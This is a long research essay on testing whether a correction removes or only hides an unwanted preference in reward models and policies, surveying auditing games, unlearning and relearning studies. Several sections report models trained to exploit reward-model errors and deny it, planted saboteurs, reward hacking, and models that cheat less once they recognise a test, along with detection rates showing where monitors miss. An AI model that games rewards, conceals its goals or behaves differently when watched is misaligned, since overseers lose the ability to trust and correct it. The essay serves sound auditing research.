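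A controlled experiment shows more clearly why principles can matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before training them on examples of behaviour. They trained two models on the same cheese preferences, after giving one documents that attributed those preferences to pro-American values and the other documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model became more pro-American on questions of policy, while the second came to prefer accessible art and fashion (The Decoder, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*).

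The examples alone could not determine which values the models learned, just as comparisons of answers can be consistent with more than one underlying reward. The same method cut misaligned behaviour in tests like Anthropic's from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Li and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasts under reinforcement learning that favours misaligned behaviour.

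### How widely good behaviour spreads

Other results suggest that examples of good behaviour can teach more than narrow habits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to improve scores on public benchmarks for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations.

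OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations had broad benefits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, adding a small amount of this training improved scores on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking and deception. Later training on harmful examples undid less of the improvement than it did in a comparison model.

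These studies found improvement across many settings, which is good evidence that the training changed more than one habit. They did not search for every context where the old behaviour might remain. A model can improve on 44 benchmarks and still show the old behaviour in response to a cue that none of them contains, as GPT-4o did after its second round of training.

Anthropic's own researchers have stayed cautious. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods (better advice, documents or stories) to stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that reinforces exploitation.

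## Models with a deliberately planted preference

When a corrected model passes a test, either the preference is gone or the test was too weak to find it. Researchers can check the test by planting a preference in a model and seeing whether the test detects it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a preference for whatever reward models score highly, even where users would dislike the result. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it.

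### Teaching a model about 52 errors

Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. In this fiction, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. A language model generated roughly 520,000 documents, including news stories and paper abstracts, that presented the errors as the findings of an Oxford study. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, which taught it about the errors but barely changed how often it exploited them.

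They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward for exploiting them. They held out the other five by removing from the example answers any conversation where one of them could have applied. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance.

| Stage of training | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
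|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The first row is above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

### One preference or 47 habits

One held-out error was reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The only link between such verses and chocolate in recipes is that the documents attribute both preferences to reward models. Training that produced 47 separate habits would not explain why the model started writing these verses. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, exploitation of the held-out errors rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the increase in the original run depended on what the model had learned about reward models.

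Another test used errors that appeared in none of the training documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a new quirk, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. After training, the model adopted the quirk more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to mathematicians or other groups. If the model had learned only a fixed set of habits, the attribution would not have made this difference.

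Both tests have flaws. The filter missed a few example answers that exploited held-out errors. Exploitation of those errors still rose in a version trained without example answers, but reinforcement learning could have strengthened it there if those errors appeared alongside trained ones. The news-article effect also appeared, more weakly on average, in models that had never seen the documents. Together, the tests still make a general preference much more likely than 47 separate habits.

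Fixing errors one at a time might leave a model's general preference for exploiting them intact. If a developer penalises chocolate in savoury recipes, the model might stop adding it because it has learned that this reward model penalises it, and go on exploiting the other 51 errors. It could also learn a new exploit just by reading about it, whereas the policy in the Dynalize experiment had to find new exploits through trial and error. A lasting correction would have to change the general preference. How hard that would be is unknown, because Marks and colleagues audited their model without trying to correct it.

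The model was trained to hide its preference. One of the 47 reward-model errors was a heavy penalty for answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. When given prompts designed to extract a confession, the model discussed reward-model errors in 39% of its answers before reinforcement learning and 3% afterwards. Its exploitation of held-out errors rose from 34% to 45% over the same training, so its denials were not evidence that the preference had weakened.

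### The blind audit

Three teams had up to about three days to investigate, and Team 4 had about two. To succeed, a team had to explain that the odd verses in poems came from the model exploiting reward-model errors, and identify more than 90% of those errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
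|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then sparse autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not discovered | Over 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 items in the main training corpus they received. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one tied to reward-model errors. Team 2 catalogued strange answers and traced them to related features.

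Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it to continue. The team wrote a fake private note about what the model should avoid mentioning, and some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before the team could search the data for those terms, it found a document by searching for a fictional name that the document-writing model had used repeatedly. Marks and colleagues believe the planned search would have succeeded immediately.

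Team 4 had neither the weights nor the training data. The data seems to have mattered more than the weights, because Team 3 had the weights but worked only with the model's outputs. Without the data, Team 4 could not rule out that the developer had trained each strange behaviour directly, and it identified fewer than 15% of the errors. However, Team 4 could have obtained descriptions of the errors by asking the model about the Oxford study.

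Access to the data did not guarantee success either. A researcher who tried the game in advance, with a prototype model and the same access as Teams 1 and 2, failed after nine hours. The teams also differed in size and experience, so the number of hours each took is not a fair way to rank their methods.

The fastest result came from using sparse autoencoders, but a simpler method, semantic search, could also have produced it. Semantic search ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When Marks and colleagues used Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's feature may only have picked up text about AI behaviour.

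Sparse autoencoders also found relevant features in conversations where the model exploited an error without mentioning AI. Semantic search usually failed on these conversations. Two of the features were active in over 90% of cases at the marker that opens the model's turn, which is better evidence that the features reflected something the model had learned.

The documents probably made the audit easier than a real one, because they stated the errors explicitly. A reward model's preference for padding comes from thousands of comparisons, and perhaps no document describes it.

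### The replication on Llama

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model. They used the same documents but replaced the two later stages with training directly on pairs of answers, one that exploited many errors and one that exploited few. Another round of training on pairs taught the model to resist confessing.

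The Llama model also exploited the five held-out errors more often after training. But it responded only slightly more strongly to newly reported errors when the article attributed them to reward models, and the difference could be noise. The same measure had risen by 11 percentage points in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replication therefore provides weaker evidence for a general preference.

Training on the high-scoring answers alone made the model exploit the held-out errors less often than it had after training on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed conversations where a held-out error could have applied but the answer did not exploit it, which taught the model not to exploit those errors. In paired training, neither answer would exploit the held-out error, so the comparison would not teach the model to avoid it. If this is right, the same documents can lead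 to a general preference or to narrower habits, depending on the later training method.

The team then tried two methods that had drawn information from the Claude model in the original study. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, which revealed reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples. The other has it continue ordinary text about an AI assistant, which revealed them in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods worked before the confession training but almost never afterwards.

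A public sparse autoencoder, trained without the invented documents, still contained a feature that activated when the model exploited various errors. The feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text, and the team ran no blind audit, so it is unknown whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

### Detection rates for automated auditors

Automated auditors can repeat an auditing game many times, whereas a human team can play it only once because it then knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an auditor that, in 13% of attempts, found the preference Marks and colleagues had planted. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. These rates may be optimistic, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the auditor.

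In *AuditBench*, a much larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deference to mistaken users and writing code that only passes the known tests. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

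| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing ordinary text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
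| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs, and they helped only when a second language model supplied many varied prompts. On its own, the auditor often used the tools badly or not at all.

Five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned a behaviour from documents and had the weaker confession training. The same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger confession training. The auditor also missed useful evidence. For the model that wrote code only to pass known tests, sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic coding questions.

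Success also depended on the behaviour, so the tool with the highest average was not always best for a particular preference. Conversation alone reliably revealed flattery, which appears in ordinary answers, but revealed deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. Reports from the other auditor raised that to 41 but cut detection of a concern for animal welfare from 60 attempts to 37, partly because they drew the auditor towards other explanations.

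These rates limit what a developer can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose that before the audit the developer thinks the preference is as likely to be present as absent, and suppose the auditor never raises false alarms. After one unsuccessful search with a 58% detection rate, the chance that the preference is present is still about 30%. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, that chance would be about 44%. Repeated searches would lower these figures, but not by much if they all miss the preference for the same reason.

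*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because the auditor has to submit ten guesses whether or not it has found anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models in a smaller test. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide the sabotage, so the result may not extend to preferences that are harder to detect.

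### Whether planted preferences resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that planted preferences may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the benefits of auditing tools carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found strong evidence that the planting method matters. They used seven methods to train small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested four tools that read or change activations, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

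The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8% when the team blended the quirk into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how an unwanted preference would arise. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk only from another model's answers. OpenAI's reuse of answers containing goblins could have spread the goblin habit in a similar way. These results suggest that tests on the usual planted models overstate how well such tools work. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the blended version was not the hardest to read on every measure.

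The best results also usually came from comparing the model's activations with those from before it learned the quirk. A developer may have an earlier version to compare with, but ordinary training changes many other things at the same time.

Planting a preference can also damage a model, which may make the preference look easier or harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and audited 163 of them. Among models with the gender bias, a tool that reads activations found less about the bias in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Among models with the race bias, it found more in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy. These are only correlations, so the damage may not have caused the differences.

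One reply to the objection is to make planted models more realistic. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of answers and then moving the weights partway back towards the original model. In one example, moving them a fifth of the way back left the planted bias about as strong and restored some of the lost ability. Another is to test each tool on models made in many different ways, as Szablewski and colleagues and *AuditBench* recommend. Neither approach proves that a tool will find a natural preference, but if a tool misses planted preferences under easy conditions, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing elsewhere.

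Anthropic reports that an automated auditor that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found unexpected behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. Nobody knows how many others it missed, and researchers plant preferences so that they can count what an auditor misses.

Developers trained the planted models not to confess but did not try to stop the behaviour, so much of it still appears in ordinary use. A preference that survives a correction, by contrast, may appear only in unusual contexts. The closest case in *AuditBench* is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely revealed this preference, and no tool that used activations helped. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of conversations, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found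 the preference in 29 of 32 attempts on the two models with the weaker training against confessing.

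## Tests that separate removal from concealment

In each of the seven cases, one result looked reassuring and a different kind of test exposed the problem.

| Case | Reassuring result | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A length penalty that produced overconfidence | Shorter answers | Measuring confidence and accuracy in the trained policies |
| Retraining a reward model on corrective data | Slightly higher test accuracy | A new policy that showed four of the old habits |
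| Editing a reward model's internals | No average score gap between long and short versions | A new classifier that could still detect length |
| OpenAI's models and the word "goblin" | An instruction against creatures in Codex | Running the model without the instruction |
| Penalising exploits while the policy trains | Three short runs with few exploits | Ten longer runs |
| Further training on good behaviour | Clean answers to standard questions | Prompts that resembled the insecure code |
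| Models with a deliberately planted preference | The model's denials | Errors held out of training |

None of these problems was found by retraining a model on the flaw and measuring how quickly the flaw returned. That test is common in research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its data.

The cases and the unlearning research suggest six procedures. All of them need a control, a similar model that never had the flaw. The best control is a model given the same training without the flawed reward or data, but producing it can take as much compute as the original training. Using a checkpoint from before the flaw appeared takes less compute, but that checkpoint lacks everything else the model has learned since.

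| Test | If the preference is gone | If it is concealed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Optimise against the corrected reward | The flaw stays at the control's level | The flaw grows with optimisation | Many samples or several training runs |
| 2. Add cues from the original training | Same rate as the control with the same cues | Higher rate than the control | Knowledge of the training data |
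| 3. Try forms of the flaw left out of the correction | They fall to the control's level too | They barely change | Setting some forms aside in advance |
| 4. Refit the reward head on the old data | No more bias than with the control's network | More bias than with the control's network | Little computing, but access to the weights |
| 5. Retrain briefly on the flaw | It returns as slowly as the control learns it | It returns faster | A few short training runs |
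| 6. Change the internal feature | Choices change no more than the control's | Choices change more | Access to the weights and a search for the feature |

### Optimising against the corrected reward

The sufficiency theorem requires responses from policies optimised before and after the correction. In Lamparth and colleagues' procedure for this, a developer takes at least two starting policies from different model families and applies best-of-N or a short training run to each, first with the original reward and then with the corrected one. The developer compares the quality of the answers and tracks at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, since a smaller spread weakens optimisation.

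Untargeted features matter because a correction can reduce one flaw while increasing another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers. It found that the methods that reliably reduced reward hacking also increased sycophancy, so a developer who measured only reward hacking would have judged them successful.

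Best-of-N needs no training, but choosing among 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts requires generating 64,000 answers. It also usually misses rare exploits. If one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit, a set of 64 will include one only about 0.6% of the time, whereas a long training run could make the exploit common. A training run can also mislead if it stops before quality starts to fall, as quality eventually did in the Dynalize test.

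If true quality drops, repeating the test with a weaker correction helps explain why. An improvement at half strength suggests that the correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the developer may have removed something useful.

A clean result shows only what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel" of features. It also provides no evidence about a policy already trained on the old reward.

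### Adding cues and trying other forms

To test for cues, a developer adds distinctive elements of the original training, such as its format, topic or system prompt, to ordinary questions. This test can be worth running even if only a small amount of the training data was flawed. Dubiński and colleagues found that models whose training data was only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings.

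An average across questions can hide misbehavior on some of them. When the same team asked GPT-4o models what they would wish for, some models trained on a smaller amount of insecure code misbehaved more often than models trained on a larger amount, even though the overall rate of misbehavior rose with the amount. Developers should therefore report results for each question and collect enough answers to detect rare flaws. If a flaw appears in 0.41% of answers, a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

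If the behaviour doesn't appear in a test, the developer may only have tried the wrong cues. Its appearance can also mislead, because some prompts produce it in any model. Giving the control model the same prompts would show whether these do.

Testing a correction on other forms of the flaw requires deciding in advance which forms to leave uncorrected. Suppose a model pads its answers with repetition, needless lists and long introductions. The developer could correct the first two and keep the third for testing. If long introductions become as rare as in the control, the correction has extended beyond the forms it targeted, but if they remain common, it was limited to those forms.

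A narrow correction does not prove that the model has one general preference for padding, since it may have three separate habits. Some forms of the flaw may also appear in the corrective data, as a few held-out errors did when Marks and colleagues planted their preference. Long introductions might also disappear because the model now writes too little about everything, which the developer can check by including questions that need long answers.

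### Refitting the reward head

This test asks whether a corrected reward model's network could still support the old preference. The developer freezes the network, discards the reward head and fits a new one to the original, biased comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w′ · (h_A − h_B))

Here h_A and h_B are the last-layer activations for the two answers, and w′ is the new list of weights. The developer then measures how much the new head favours padding. The network processes each answer once, and fitting w′ takes little computation.

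The test's result is known in advance when the correction is a score penalty or an edit to the head. These corrections leave the network unchanged, so the old data can bring the old preference back. The test is more informative after retraining or an edit to the activations.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a related question in very small networks that compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. They trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, B. When they kept the compressing part fixed, restoring a single number in the output layer raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. When they trained that part too, the same repair left the AUROC at 0.501, and a linear classifier trained on the four numbers did little better, at 0.511. More flexible classifiers could still detect some trace of B.

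A reward head is linear, so a new head can fail to recover a preference that the network still encodes nonlinearly. Recovering the preference doesn't prove that the network retained it, because almost any language model represents the length of its text, and a new head fitted to data that favours length will learn to reward it. The developer should therefore also fit a head to the control's network using the same data. If both heads are equally biased, the bias may have come entirely from the data.

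### Timing the flaw's return

In a relearning test, the developer briefly trains the corrected model on the flaw and compares it with a control given the same training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this test can distinguish models with almost identical outputs.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were nearly identical. When both models were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A similar experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division, gave the same result.

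*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked several tests on models already known to either retain or lack the facts in question. GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B learned the birthplaces of invented people, and Kaleem then made them stop giving the birthplaces of 48 of them. In some copies, Kaleem froze the lower layers during this second stage, so those layers must still have encoded the facts. The control models never learned those 48 birthplaces.

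The models' answers to questions barely distinguished the suppressed models from the controls (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). A relearning test distinguished them better (0.65 to 0.80). In this test, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, compared with retraining on people it had never been taught about.

Results from different tests can go on one scale:

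position = (model − control) / (uncorrected model − control)

The table shows positions for Qwen3. A position of 0 matches the control, and 1 matches the model before correction. NPO trains a model away from its old answers, while RMU pushes its activations towards a random direction.

| Model | Linear classifier on activations | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the facts | 0 | 0 |
| Learned them, with no unlearning | 1 | 1 |
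| Suppressed, with lower layers frozen | 0.78–1.00 | 1.3–3.2 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.01–0.11 | 0.70–0.84 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 |

NPO and RMU removed what a linear classifier could read about the facts, but left something that helped the model relearn them. The exact relearning positions are uncertain because the scale becomes unstable when the two reference models are close together. The AUROC for NPO was also only 0.58 to 0.61.

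Kaleem also found a sign of suppression that requires only output probabilities. In GPT-2, the average log-probability of the correct city was −9.0 for the control, but between −28 and −46 for the models that had unlearned it. Never having learned a fact would not explain such a low probability. Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability by 10 to 17 for people no model had learned about. A similar comparison might work for preferences. If a corrected model mentioned goblins far less often than a model that never had the goblin reward, that would suggest suppression.

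The choice of retraining data can change the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared retraining on text about the same topic as the forgotten facts with retraining on text that shared their sentence structure. In one setting, the same-topic text restored nothing even after many steps, while the same-structure text restored the forgotten words after a few. A developer who tried only the same-topic text would have concluded that the facts were gone.

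### Retained knowledge or retained preference

Researchers often treat any recovery as proof of suppression, which is reasonable for facts but less so for preferences, because a preference is more than knowledge. For example, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains models on text that excludes the answers to the test questions, and takes any improvement to mean that the information was still there. A model can encode exactly what flattery is and which graders reward it without tending to flatter anyone. A little training might then make it flatter, because it only has to learn to use information it already has.

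Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 reward-model errors. This barely changed how often the model exploited the errors, and later training produced the preference for exploiting them. If someone corrected the finished model and it then relearned the exploits quickly, the cause could be a remaining preference or only knowledge of the errors. Comparing it with the original Haiku would not show which, because the original lacked that knowledge. A better control would be the copy that was trained on the documents but had no further training. If the corrected model relearned no faster than that copy, its speed would be evidence only of knowledge.

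A developer could also retrain both copies on a few of the errors and test them on the rest. If the corrected model still has the general preference, its exploitation of the other errors should increase more than that of the copy that only read about them. Ordinary flaws, such as a reward that favours padding, are harder to test because every language model can already write a long answer. For these, the control should have the same abilities and the same amount of training, but under a reward that never favoured padding.

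### Turning suppression into removal

Distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, may turn suppression into removal when the learner is a new network. Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the English-only model, and it later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They then trained new networks to copy models in which ordinary unlearning methods had suppressed a capability. These networks behaved like the models they copied but relearned the capability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

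Training a network from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

The damaged model is then repaired by training it on the suppressed model's outputs. A larger α erases more of the old network and requires more training to repair, while β sets the scale of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining required. The method also slowed relearning on a test of dangerous knowledge with the larger Gemma 2 2B, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because the repair used too little data.

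These experiments tested distillation on abilities and knowledge, so they don't show whether it would also remove a preference. A developer could train a new reward model to reproduce scores with a length penalty already subtracted. There would then be no separate, unpenalised score to recover, but the new model would also learn any errors in the corrected scores. A new policy would likewise copy any flaws its teacher still showed on the training prompts. Subliminal learning might carry over other traits, and a partly damaged copy of the teacher may be more vulnerable to this than a new network because it still resembles the teacher.

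Longer training is another possible route to removal. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, taught small networks an invented grammar and then continued training on text that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the other rules but could still interpret them in context. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate doubled the time until the behaviour stopped and quadrupled the time until the internal representation faded. A developer who stops training when the behaviour looks right would therefore stop well before the representation fades. Adding a term that pulled the weights towards their earlier values delayed or prevented the fading.

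### Changing the internal feature

An intervention test changes a feature inside the network and measures the effect on scores or choices. To test for a length preference, the developer could add increasing amounts of the length direction to an answer's activations. If the preference survives, the score should rise with the amount added. Otherwise, the score should change no more than it would with the same amount of an unrelated direction.

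The intervention has to come before the correction in the computation. If an edit has set the head's weight on the length direction to zero, adding that direction at the last layer cannot change the score. Adding it several layers earlier tests whether length still affects the score through another path.

It is difficult to know which parts of a reward model to intervene on. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two ways of ranking them. One calculated how much each part appeared to add to the score. The other swapped that part's activations between a better and a worse answer and measured how the score changed. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for a Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. A developer who intervened only on the parts that appeared to add most to the score could therefore easily miss the parts that actually change it.

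A null result is weak evidence if other parts of the network compensate for the change. A positive result can be misleading if the intervention pushes activations to values that no real input produces, as the tenfold increase in GPT-2 medium may have done.

A larger output also does not prove that a feature has returned. In one experiment by Samanta and colleagues, changing the output layer raised the suppressed networks' output for B again, but the output was higher when B was absent than when it was present. A valid recovery has to restore the distinction between cases with and without the feature. For padding, the model has to score a padded answer above a concise one with the same content, not just raise both scores.

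### A worked verdict

The tests apply to different meanings of "preference".

| Test | The reward function's scores | The internal features | The policy's own tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Optimise | Tests scores where optimisation leads | No direct evidence | Tests new policies, but not existing ones |
| 2. Add cues | Tests scores on answers to cued prompts | No direct evidence | Tests choices directly |
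| 3. Try other forms | Tests scores beyond the correction | Weak evidence of a shared cause | Tests choices beyond the correction |
| 4. Refit the head | Does not test the current scores | Tests what a new linear head could use | Does not apply |
| 5. Retrain briefly | Shows how easily the bias returns | Shows that something remains, but not what | Shows how easily the habit returns |
| 6. Change the feature | Tests whether the feature affects scores | Tests the mechanism directly | Tests whether the feature affects choices |

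Suppose a developer retrains a reward model to stop favouring repetition and needless lists, then trains a new policy on it. The developer runs the same tests on this pair of models, an uncorrected pair, and a control pair that never had the bias. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Measurement | Uncorrected | Corrected | Control | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers with repetition or needless lists | 60% | 14% | 12% | 0.04 |
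| 2. The same, with cues from the original training | 70% | 38% | 15% | 0.42 |
| 3. Answers with long introductions, a form left out | 40% | 31% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 4. Bonus for padding from a refitted head | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 5. Padded answers after 50 steps of retraining | 72% | 55% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 6. Rise in score after adding the length direction | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The correction concealed the preference for length rather than removing it. The corrected policy is almost as good as the control in the first row, but the results for cues and long introductions show that padding survives elsewhere, and the intervention shows that length still affects the reward model's scores. The correction worked on two forms of padding in ordinary prompts, and the developer should extend it to other forms and contexts.

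The refitted head is weak evidence for this conclusion. Its position is 0.50, but even the control's head learned a bonus of 1.0, so most of the bias came from the old data. Fast relearning is also ambiguous by itself. If the cued answers, the long introductions and the intervention had all matched the control, retained knowledge would explain fast relearning better than a retained preference would.

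### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests assume that a policy acts the same way when nobody is testing it, but recent models more often show signs of recognising tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an investigator with access to the model's internals found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected its behaviour. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the behaviour became better or worse.

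In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it shows how a flaw could disappear in tests and remain when the model is in ordinary use.

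Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' success rates at respecting warnings were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

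Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, but telling it that it was being tested did not. Infobae reports that models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions.

A policy's behaviour can shift in either direction when it recognises a test, so a developer cannot correct for this by adding a fixed margin. Comparing test results with anonymised records of real use is more reliable. If no such records exist, the developer can repeat each test with a different stated purpose and report how much the results vary. Refitting a reward head avoids the problem because it does not depend on a policy's behaviour. Interventions on a policy avoid it only in part, since the policy's activations may also differ when it recognises a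 test.

### Whether an unused preference still exists

Suppose no realistic prompt brings a flaw back, but an intervention on the model's activations does. On a behavioural view, the preference is gone, because a preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another, and a tendency that never affects a choice doesn't help predict behaviour. Any capable language model can write flattery, so it must contain the mechanisms for doing so. If eliciting a behaviour with a strong enough intervention proved a preference for it, nearly every model would count as having nearly every preference. The surviving mechanism may even be useful, for instance in recognising flattery in someone else's writing.

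On a mechanistic view, the preference is whatever inside the model would produce the choices, so it can exist even while inactive. Which prompts count as realistic also changes. For example, OpenAI's instruction kept goblins out of Codex's output until users received a command that deleted the instruction. Kaleem's suppressed models and controls gave nearly the same answers, but the same retraining affected them differently, and only their internal differences explain why.

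Activity inside a model can also be a sign of behaviour that a test misses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but a feature associated with a toxic persona was more active in it than in a comparison model. The cheating model also misbehaved more on some other tests.

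The definition of removal used here covers scores and choices on any input, so a mechanism that no input could activate would not count as a concealed preference. In principle, this supports the behavioural view. But nobody can test every input, so a surviving mechanism is still a reason to doubt that the tests covered enough inputs. That doubt matters most when other people can change the model. Users of a hosted model can usually change only the prompt. But anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, and developers routinely train their own models further, so 50 steps of retraining are a realistic condition for those models.
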